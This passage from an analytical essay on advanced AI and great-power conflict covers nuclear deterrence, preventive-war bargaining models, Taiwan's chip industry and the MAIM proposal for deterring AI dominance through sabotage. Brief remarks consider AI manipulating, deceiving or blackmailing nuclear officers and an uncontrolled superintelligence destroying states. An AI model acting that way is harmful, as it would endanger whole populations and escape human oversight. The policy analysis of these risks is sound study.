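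He also argues more generally that a first strike would involve thousands of sensors, weapons, programs and people, and that nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. A superintelligent adviser might design a better plan than any general, but it would have no sound way to calculate the plan's chance of success. Even a cyberattack that paralysed the enemy's command system would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

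Fearon draws partly on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Geist argues that combining data from many sensors to track every target may be computationally intractable, meaning that no feasible computer could solve the problem, however good its software. Such results usually concern the hardest cases, and practical methods often do well on ordinary ones. But a state hiding its missiles would deliberately make the case as hard as it could, so the theoretical result is more relevant here than in, for example, planning delivery routes.

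Fearon is also right to object to a debate in which one side can invent any capability it likes. If the reply to every countermeasure is that superintelligence would find a way round it, no evidence could count against the claim. Aschenbrenner's appeal to unknown ways of deactivating nuclear weapons has this problem. His claims about sensors, drones and interceptors are specific enough to examine.

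Fearon's case is weakest on timing. He compares an attacker's new methods with the countermeasures a defender could adopt, but a government may need more than a decade to design and build a new class of submarine. If the leader could do research and production ten times as fast, it might find and exploit a weakness before the defender could fix it. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken deterrence if forces stayed as they are now, and that how quickly defenders responded would depend on politics and organisation.

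The leader would face delays too. It would have to build the sensors, drones and interceptors, test them as far as possible and train people or machines to use them together, and much of this would be hard to hide. Within months, the defender could take cheaper steps, such as making decoys, dispersing its bombers or isolating its computers. It could also use its own AI, even if it were a year out of date. A leader would therefore need a large advantage in production as well as research, and would need to keep its rivals from noticing or responding for long enough to use that advantage.

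Fearon's one major exception is AI that could reliably control other people's minds, including those of enemy leaders and the officers in charge of nuclear weapons. He sees no obvious defence against this, but considers it fanciful. More limited manipulation, such as blackmailing or deceiving a few officers, is much easier to imagine, but it would not disarm a country whose forces could retaliate from many separate places.

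### What a leader could gain without a first strike

Even if nuclear deterrence survives, it does not protect every state or every interest. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and many have no nuclear-armed ally. The leading state could coerce a large part of the world without risking nuclear retaliation, although this would fall short of Bostrom's definition.

Nuclear-armed states could also lose disputes over less important interests. In Fearon's account, the stronger side usually wins a conventional war, but a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea's ruler would probably risk more to stay in power than any foreign government would risk to remove him. But he might not risk nuclear war over a fishing ground or a cyberattack on a bank.

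A patient leading state could take many small steps, none of them worth a nuclear war to its rivals. It might seize a disputed island, then cut off a rival's access to advanced chips, then draw away that rival's allies one by one. Fearon thinks that the first state to make good use of AI on the battlefield might take marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Over many years such gains could add up to dominance. But rivals would have many chances to acquire the same technology or form an alliance, so this route depends on a lead that lasts much longer than a few months.

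Small improvements in the ability to destroy nuclear forces might be dangerous even if they made no state dominant. Fearon expects threatened states to respond by building more weapons and changing how they deploy and control them, which carries its own risks. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A government that believed in a decisive advantage could be tempted to attack early even if the advantage never existed.

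### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The closest historical test of the idea is the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. No other state could reliably stop these weapons, yet the United States gained surprisingly little from its monopoly.

One reason was a shortage of bombs. The United States had two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Crews had to assemble them by hand before use, and in mid-1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed the air force's plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industrial capacity and kill as many as 2.7 million people. But it concluded that the attack alone would neither make the Soviet Union surrender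 nor stop its army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

The monopoly was not much more useful as a threat. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe in these years, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, but the ones it sent could not carry atomic bombs. The Western allies defeated the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year. Soviet troops did leave northern Iran in 1946 under American pressure. President Truman later claimed he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no evidence of one.

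It is harder to know what the American nuclear monopoly prevented. It may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but Stalin may not have been planning one. Even if the monopoly did deter an attack, that would show only that the bomb helped the United States defend what it had, not that it allowed the United States to dominate the Soviet Union.

The period also bears on the fifth premise, about willingness. American leaders had little desire for another war, and they cut the armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947. Bostrom thought that a human group with a decisive advantage would be less likely to use it than a superintelligence would be, partly because people dislike enormous gambles and have trouble acting together. A government would probably decline a gamble with a 50% chance of world domination and a 50% chance of national destruction.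 But a dictator who expected to lose everything anyway might accept it.

The American lead was also shorter than Washington expected. In 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, a close copy of an American design that its spies had obtained from the Manhattan Project. A government with the best AI could misjudge its rivals in the same way, particularly since running a stolen model, unlike testing a bomb, produces no explosion for foreign instruments to detect.

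The comparison fails in several respects, some of which make an AI lead look more dangerous. AI might design a better version of itself and build the factory for it, which an atomic bomb could not do. American planners could use their advantage only by killing enormous numbers of civilians, and Truman was reluctant to do that again. AI might disable an enemy's forces with few deaths, so a leader would have fewer moral reasons to hold back. The shortage of plutonium that limited the early stockpile also has no exact equivalent in AI, because a company can copy a finished model at once onto all the chips it has.

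Deterrence is also stronger now than it was between 1945 and 1949, when the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons and no practical way to destroy American cities. Any state that takes the lead in AI will face rivals that can already destroy its cities, and it would have to remove that threat completely before it could dominate them.

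## Preventive war: would a state attack rather than be overtaken?

A state that saw a rival gaining a dangerous lead in AI might attack while it still had a chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. In a pre-emptive war, by contrast, a state attacks to forestall an assault that it thinks is imminent. Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a pre-emptive war may be legal, while a preventive one usually is not.

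### Why states fight when they could bargain

War is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides want. Suppose two states dispute a territory. Each expects that fighting would win it half of the territory on average, but with losses equal to a tenth of the territory's value. Each therefore expects to end up with 40% of that value, so any division that gives both of them more is better than war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why leaders who understand this don't agree on such a division.

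He gave two main answers. One is that states know more about their own strength and determination than their rivals do, and have reasons to lie about both. The other is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to go on sharing the territory, and its leaders may mean it. But once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court will make it keep its promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good. This can happen even if neither state is especially aggressive and both understand the situation perfectly.

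### A worked example

Suppose the disputed stake is worth 1 today and w in the future, after the balance of power has shifted. If the declining state fights now, it permanently wins a share p but suffers losses of c. If we assume those losses also last, war now is worth (1+w)(p−c). If the state waits and fights after the shift, it wins only a share q.

To keep the peace, the rising state can offer at most the whole stake today, which is worth 1. After the shift it has no reason to offer more than its rival could get by fighting, which is q−c, or nothing if q−c is negative. The declining state therefore attacks if:

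(1+w)(p−c) > 1 + w × max(0, q−c)

If p = 0.5, c = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 + 0.4w and the right side is 1, so the state attacks if w is above 1.5. The rising state would give up everything it has today to avoid the war, but that isn't enough, because it can't give away its future strength.

A smaller shift in power makes war less attractive:

| Share the declining state would win in a later war (q) | It attacks now if w is above |
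|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 6 |
| 0.5 (no shift) | It never attacks |

The speed of the shift matters because it affects w. Suppose leaders care equally about each of the next ten years. If the shift comes after five years, the periods before and after it are equally long, so w is 1 and none of the cases in the table leads to war. If it comes after one year, w is 9 and every case except the last leads to war. A fast takeoff would therefore be more dangerous than a slow one that ended with the same balance of power.

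The political scientist Robert Powell gave a more general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War becomes unavoidable if the amount that the rising state could secure by fighting grows by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. In the first example, if war costs both states the same, the rising state could secure 0.4(1+w) by fighting now and 0.8w by fighting after the shift. Peace saves both states' costs, a total of 0.2(1+w). The increase exceeds this saving only if w is above 3.

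The threshold of 1.5 is lower because the simplified example, like Fearon's model, lets the rising state make all the offers and keep everything that a later peace saves. If the declining state could secure that saving for itself, it would get 0.2 of the future stake instead of nothing. Peace therefore depends on how much of the saving the rising state would concede when w is between 1.5 and 3, while no bargain would be enough to prevent war when w is above 3.

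### Nuclear weapons and the fear of losing them

Nuclear retaliation could easily make the losses from war, c, at least as large as p. War is then worth zero or less, while waiting is worth at least 1, so attacking is always worse than waiting, however large or sudden the shift in power.

This conclusion assumes that a state that gives way can lose only the disputed stake. A state with second-strike capability can usually count on that, because no rival can safely demand its independence. If its leaders expect to lose this capability, they could face much worse demands later. Let L be the extra loss they expect in the future, measured in the same units as the stake. Waiting is now worth 1 − wL, and the state attacks if:

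(1+w)(p−c) > 1 − wL

With a p of 0.5, a w of 9 and a very destructive war whose damage is 5, the state attacks if L is above about 5.1, so its leaders would have to believe that domination by the rival would be roughly as bad as nuclear war. Few leaders would think this of losing a trade dispute, but some might think it of losing their state or their own power. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that national pride could matter too, because leaders may value sovereignty for its own sake or fear looking unpatriotic. A war that seems worthwhile to them could therefore do their people far more harm than good.

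An attack is much more tempting if leaders think it will probably stay limited. Suppose a strike on data centres would secure the same share of the stake, but had only a 10% chance of leading to the nuclear war in the example and otherwise did the attacker almost no damage. The expected damage falls from 5 to 0.5, and a feared loss of little more than 0.1 would justify the strike. The 10% would be a guess about how an enemy government would react to an unprecedented attack, and leaders who wanted to strike would be tempted to guess low.

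The calculation depends on what the declining state's leaders expect, even if AI could never really disarm them.

### Copeland's declining powers

The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power expects a deep and unavoidable decline. His best-known case is Germany in 1914. Germany probably had the strongest army in Europe, but its leaders feared that Russia, with a much larger population and a growing economy and railway network, would overtake it within a few years. On Copeland's account, they chose war that July because they thought their chances would get worse if they waited.

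Many historians think Copeland overstates how deliberate German policy was in 1914 and gives too little weight to misjudgements in Vienna, St Petersburg and other capitals. He also attributes the Second World War to German fears of Soviet growth. These fears may help explain the war's timing, since Germany had rearmed early and its rivals were catching up, but Hitler had other reasons for planning conquest too.

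The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a closer comparison for a conflict over AI because both sides had nuclear weapons. Copeland attributes American willingness to run risks to fear of a sudden shift in the balance. Rendall and colleagues cite the crisis as evidence that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But President Kennedy rejected the air strikes that several advisers wanted. He chose a naval blockade and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A bargain was possible partly because the United States could observe from the air as the Soviet Union removed its missiles, whereas a government can't visibly remove what its researchers have learned about AI.

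Copeland's theory also has to account for powers that declined or lost an advantage without attacking. Britain accepted the rise of the United States around 1900. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. The Soviet Union fell far behind economically in the 1980s and gave up its control of Eastern Europe without a major war. Its nuclear weapons would have made a war ruinous and made decline less frightening, because nobody was likely to invade. Leaders would lose that reassurance if AI made them doubt their nuclear deterrent.

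A state may also attack when it has little chance of winning. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and Japanese leaders were desperate enough to start a disastrous war with a much stronger country because they thought waiting would leave them too weak to fight at all.

### How likely an attack over AI is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. They examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They also found that a state seemed more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

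As Jack Clark of Anthropic summarises their framework in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the risk depends on the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to q, p and c in the worked example. The fourth determines how badly the declining state expects its rival to behave later.

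Burdette and Demelash think the danger of preventive war is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders would also have to believe that they could use force without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway.

These conditions are demanding, and some are hard to combine. If AGI gives its owner enormous military power very quickly, a rival may have only a few weeks to notice, decide and attack. If AGI develops slowly enough to leave plenty of time, the rival can also hope to catch up instead of attacking.

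The finding about monopolies makes sense because a state that already has AGI has more to lose and a better chance of winning, even though it appears to have less to fear. Suppose such a state would win 0.8 of the stake by fighting now, with war losses of 0.1, but only 0.5 once its rival caught up. It attacks if w is above 1, a lower threshold than the 1.5 in the first example, even though the shift in power is smaller. Copeland's theory also predicts that the most dangerous state is the strongest one when it expects to decline. On this reasoning, an American government with a temporary lead might be a greater danger than China, although people debating preventive war often assume that China would attack to stop the United States.

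Mueller adds that a motive is not enough to cause a war, because deterrence also has to fail. Wars between states are rare, even though rivalry and hostility have always been common. In his view, the largest wars are the easiest to deter because the harm they would do is obvious, and leaders are more likely to try something small or deniable, such as sabotage. China's leaders might not have a motive to attack, since an attack would defeat the purpose of a fast-follower strategy and they might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

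### Whether leaders would believe in the danger

Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since nobody has seen one. It is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop a rival from training computer programs that look harmless. Weisiger thinks the military benefits of getting AGI first would be limited, and he expects preventive war to be unlikely as long as leaders agree with him.

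This protection has already weakened. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A politician can say this without expecting AI to overturn nuclear deterrence, but a foreign government has to decide how seriously to take it. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do to its rivals, but he admits that AI companies influence such beliefs more than the American government does.

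Clark points out that informing leaders about powerful AI would help them prepare for it, but could also convince them that they have to attack. Keeping them ignorant is a poor solution, because their doubts could disappear suddenly. If a rival's AI began to improve at an obviously explosive rate, leaders who had ignored the subject for years would have to decide how to respond within weeks, with no plans for a limited response and no experience of negotiating about AI. Rendall and colleagues consider war especially likely in that situation.

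### The difficulty of destroying an AI programme

In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in a single air raid. Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and the reactor was one visible target. Even so, Iraq then pursued a bomb in secret and on a larger scale.

An American or Chinese AI programme would be much harder to destroy. The possible targets Mueller lists are laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who work on them. Destroying a data centre would not erase a model if copies existed elsewhere, and the researchers would still know how to train the next one. Mueller thinks crippling the American AI industry would take far more than a few low-casualty strikes. An attack that large would look like the start of a general war.

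A strike could still destroy many chips and delay a training run. But the worked example assumes that war settles the dispute permanently. If a strike only delays the rival by a year, the attacker gets one more year of rough equality and then faces a stronger, angrier rival. A short delay would mainly help an attacker that was close to AGI itself and needed only a few months to overtake its rival.

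In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Iran was already at war, and neither host country has nuclear weapons, so the attack is weak evidence about whether a state would start a war with a nuclear power over AI.

Burdette and Demelash recommend scattering, hardening and duplicating data centres so that AI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whether or not it wins the race. These measures should discourage an attack because they reduce its chance of success without directly threatening anyone. But they cost money and could slow AI development, so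 competing companies may resist them. A rival might also decide to attack before the work made the targets harder to hit.

### Wars over a shift that never comes

Uncertainty can cause a preventive war even if the balance of power isn't changing. In the first example, suppose the declining state only suspects that its rival is about to gain a large advantage. The state can expect 0.4 of the future stake if the suspicion is wrong and nothing if it is right. With a w of 9, it attacks if it thinks the chance of the shift is more than about one in six. If its estimate is just above that level and well calibrated, about five out of six such wars would be fought to prevent an advantage the rival was never going to gain.

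A rival that was not close to AGI would want to prove it, but a state that was close would also deny it. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that Iraq had largely abandoned. Iraq's denials were not very convincing because it had lied before and a government that still had such programmes would have denied it too.

War can also begin because both sides are too confident. If each expects to win 0.7 of the stake and lose the equivalent of 0.1 by fighting, each will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 0.6. Their minimum demands add up to 1.2 times the stake, so no division can satisfy both. Rendall and colleagues think AI could cause such misjudgements because it is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken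 into its computer systems.

Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertainty makes the period before AGI more dangerous than its arrival. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises. She proposes developing AGI quickly but visibly, with governments able to follow test results and how much computing power rivals use. She also hopes AGI would help leaders predict how others will react to their decisions.

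Better information would prevent some wars, including those in which both sides expect to win, but it would not solve the commitment problem. If accurate indicators showed that a rival would pull far ahead within a year, the declining state would know when to attack. Faster development would also shorten the time before the shift and so raise w. Kreps's proposal therefore works best if the leading states advance at about the same pace.

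Another approach is to improve the declining state's prospects. In the first example, a reliable guarantee of a fifth of the later stake would raise the threshold for war from 1.5 to 3. Mueller suggests joint AI development, technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies, or an international project in which America's allies could restrain the United States. He thinks such arrangements work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour, so that neither side gains much by cheating. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help states make binding commitments. That would address the problem directly, but AGI may arrive too late, because states need the commitment before one of them becomes dominant.

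### Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its own. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has long been deliberately vague about whether it would fight to defend the island. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

The chip industry gives both the United States and China another reason to care about Taiwan. If China expected to lose the AI race, it could blockade the island or damage its factories, which would cut off the chips that American companies rely on. Chinese leaders might expect this to carry a smaller risk of nuclear war than bombing data centres in the United States. China might also lose less of its AI capability than the United States would, because the United States already restricts China's access to the most advanced chips.

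American leaders, in turn, might see a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan as a bid to control the supply of AI. That would give them more reason to intervene, even if Beijing's motives were mainly nationalist. China would probably gain little from captured chip factories, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and software, and on engineers who might leave or refuse to cooperate. But an American government might not want to rely on the factories being useless to China during a crisis.

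Cutting off the supply of chips would be a slow way to stop an intelligence explosion. American companies could keep using the chips they already have, and if better software alone could drive the explosion, those might be enough. To have much effect, China would have to act well before AGI was close, when the evidence for a dangerous shift in power was still weak. The danger is probably greater in a crisis that begins for some other reason, such as a declaration of independence or a collision at sea. Fear of losing the AI race could then make leaders on both sides less willing to back down.

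## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Leaders who would not start a war over a rival's AI programme might still sabotage it. If every government expects this, the threat alone might stop any of them from trying to dominate the others through AI. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed this kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

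### What the proposal claims

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival could control it. If the rival could control it, the rival might dominate them, and if not, the AI might destroy them. States therefore have a strong reason to disable such a project before it succeeds.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes two claims. The descriptive claim is that mutual sabotage will happen by default, and the normative claim is that governments should make this situation more stable. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents the descriptive claim more cautiously, as a dynamic that states "may soon enter".

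Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that states could already carry out the threat. The most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge data centres, which are hard to hide or put underground. Most AI companies also have poor security and rely on fragile supply chains for their chips.

A state would start with covert interference in a rival's AI project and, if the project continued, move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. This gradual escalation would give the rival several chances to stop. To make the arrangement safer, governments would discuss which projects they considered intolerable, build data centres far from cities, let each other inspect them and avoid protecting them too heavily.

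### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | An enemy's cities and population | An AI project |
| Time of the attack | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival has superintelligence |
| Trigger | The launch of nuclear weapons | Signs of a bid for dominance |
| Source of stability | Retaliatory forces that can survive an attack | AI projects that remain vulnerable to attack |

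A threat to destroy a rival's AI project is easier to believe than a threat to destroy a city, because carrying it out would kill far fewer people. But the loss of a project is also easier to endure, because the rival can rebuild it.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that the proposal reverses the logic that kept the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war. He explains that peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM involves striking first and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But the United States and China could respond with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

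Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks or may lack, including the ability to identify an attacker and to retaliate after a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because a state would be acting against a dangerous project, not responding to an attack. This seems right, but it doesn't address the other features, such as a clear trigger and a strike that reliably works.

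For MAIM to deter a bid for dominance, five things have to be true:

1. Rivals can see the bid in time to stop it.
2. They agree on what counts as one.
3. Sabotage would work, and would delay the project enough to matter.
4. Retaliation would stay limited.
5. Each side believes all this of the other.

### Seeing a bid for dominance in time

Governments can count chips and data centres, but these may be poor guides to AI progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data could matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had developed far more cheaply than comparable American ones.

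Arnold also warns of false alarms. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, for example, American officials might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Such errors could be common even with good intelligence, because real bids for superintelligence would be rare. Suppose the chance that a rival has begun one in a given year is 5%. If spies would detect 90% of real bids but also raise an alarm in 10% of the years without one, about two-thirds of their alarms would be false. Demanding stronger evidence might cut false alarms to 1% of the years without a bid, but the spies might then miss half of the real bids.

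An intelligence explosion inside a company would be even harder to detect. If better software drove it, the company might not need new buildings or chips, and its best models might be unreleased. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR needed eleven weeks to assess the company, and eleven weeks is more than 40% of a six-month takeoff. A foreign intelligence agency would have to work without that cooperation, and its government would then still have to decide what to do.

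Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, an intelligence explosion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time to respond. This is plausible for a takeoff lasting two years but doubtful for one lasting six months. Delaney describes a middle range in which MAIM could work, with takeoff slow enough for China to notice but fast enough to threaten it.

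Spies inside a company might learn much more than satellites could, but relying on them makes MAIM depend on imperfect security. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want American companies not to adopt the strongest protections, so that other countries could follow their progress. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. The two aims are compatible only if companies can keep out terrorists but not Chinese spies. This may be possible because terrorists have far fewer resources, but the policy would be awkward to defend to Congress.

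Inspections could replace some of the spying, but David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this plan is circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. He concludes that they might have to threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, which would look much more like blackmail.

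### Agreeing on what counts as one

The clearest red line that Hendrycks and his colleagues offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. Abecassis objects that companies would approach this line gradually. If people do 20% of a company's research this year, 10% next year and 5% the year after, no single step clearly justifies an attack. Once AI does all of it, there may be almost no time left to respond.

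It is also hard to forbid dangerous progress while allowing the rest. A model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid. They add that laws often use vague words like "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. But they consider "AGI" too vague to be a useful red line.

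The legal comparison is weak because courts decide what "reasonable" means, and states have no such court above them. The power grid example is better, though rivals may have not attacked the grid for other reasons. A vague threat may also deter an extreme act, such as blacking out a country, better than it deters one more small improvement to a model.

Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could monitor this more easily, and there would be more time to recover from a mistake. But such a rule would prevent advanced AI development and so delay its benefits. It resembles Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI, which its members would enforce by airstrike if necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier red lines if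 full automation came too close to superintelligence.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

Three RAND researchers published an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). In Mazarr's later summary of their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Attacks on a few sites would be more practical, but the rival might move its work elsewhere.

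Abecassis also expects sabotage to delay AI development without stopping it. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. He has not seen even unrestricted attacks halt AI development in an exercise. These games had few players and are weak evidence of how real attacks would go, but they do suggest that people in this position choose to tolerate sabotage and continue.

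Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well try. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and would have to spend 5 on the project. If abandoning the project gains nothing, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of escaping sabotage is above 5%.

The result changes if giving up also persuades the rival to give up. If the government values this mutual restraint at 40, it should try only if its chance of escaping sabotage is above 45%. Sabotage that works slightly more than half the time could then be enough to deter it. This is a good reason to combine the threat with an offer of restraint. A government that thinks its rival will race anyway would still be very hard to deter, because it would not expect mutual restraint in return for giving up.

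How much delay is enough depends on who causes it. If China is six months behind the United States, a six-month delay could let it catch up. Russia has a much weaker AI industry and might need to delay the Americans for many years. In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that stealing a model could also narrow the gap. MAIM therefore seems more workable between close competitors than as a way for every nuclear power to protect itself. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that Russia might prefer open war if it lost hope of either sabotaging the leaders or stealing their models.

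They also argue that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that deterrence could slow AI progress but is unlikely to stop it permanently. The evidence supports this conclusion better than the much stronger claim that no state would dare to seek dominance.

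*Against racing to AGI* warns that if a rival could protect its project from cyberattacks and other limited sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection combined with a refusal to negotiate as proof of hostile intentions. But companies also protect their data centres against thieves, terrorists and power cuts, so protection alone would prove very little.

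### Whether retaliation would stay limited

The threat of sabotage must also remain credible when the victim threatens to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might fear the risk of nuclear war more than the possibility of American domination. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American threat as evidence that vague deterrence works, but if it does, it could also deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

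An attack could also look larger than the attacker intended. Data centres that train AI may serve banks, hospitals and armed forces too, and a government might not know at first whether an attack on one was the beginning of a wider war. Starting with small, covert actions would reduce this risk, but these are the actions a rival is most likely to ignore.

Delaney gives reasons to expect restraint from the United States. Few American voters care much about dominating the world through AI, but most would care about avoiding nuclear war. China would probably agree to slow its own AI development in return. But an American president might not want to look weak by giving in, particularly after an attack on American soil.

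He puts rough probabilities on three steps:

| Step, assuming the earlier ones hold | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects an American lead in superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down | 60% |

Multiplying all three probabilities gives about 25%. Delaney treats this as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more, but his second step already includes a delay of that length. By his numbers, attacks therefore have about a 42% chance of causing such a delay, and 25% is the chance that they do and the United States then backs down. The remaining 17% covers the cases in which China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down, which are probably the most dangerous.

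The threat of sabotage could even encourage a race. Mazarr notes that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to prevent the attack. A government that feared sabotage would then have a reason to hurry and hide its progress. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia.

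Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would bring poor information, sudden breakthroughs and pressure to strike early, with or without MAIM. They are probably right that the race is the source of these dangers, but a public promise to sabotage rivals could still make them worse. The defence of MAIM therefore depends on the talks, inspections and gradual escalation that would go with it, and governments might adopt the threats without ever agreeing on these other measures.

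### Whether each side believes it

Even a workable threat won't deter anyone who thinks it is a bluff. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and Delaney thinks American leaders might dismiss another one. He also reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may make its threat very late.

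Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. However, Mazarr judged in early 2026 that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM yet. American officials assumed their country was ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Mazarr's assessment came before METR's findings on Anthropic, which could have made sudden change seem more likely to both governments.

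Mazarr proposes an alternative called "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other's AI development, keep up in AI and make its own society harder to disrupt. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy also relies on resilience.

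These proposals conflict with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. Mazarr's case for protecting them relies on his expectation that superintelligence will emerge slowly and unevenly, without giving any state a sudden chance to disarm the others. If he is right, protecting projects would make a rash attack less tempting, and rivals would lose little. But if one company's AI began to improve explosively, the same protection could leave other governments unable to stop it without going to war.

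## Racing: the security dilemma and the risk of losing control of AI

A government that can neither stop a rival's AI programme by force nor trust the rival to slow down may speed up its own. If both sides do this, each has less time to make its AI safe, and the winner could lose control of its system.

### How a false belief can start a race

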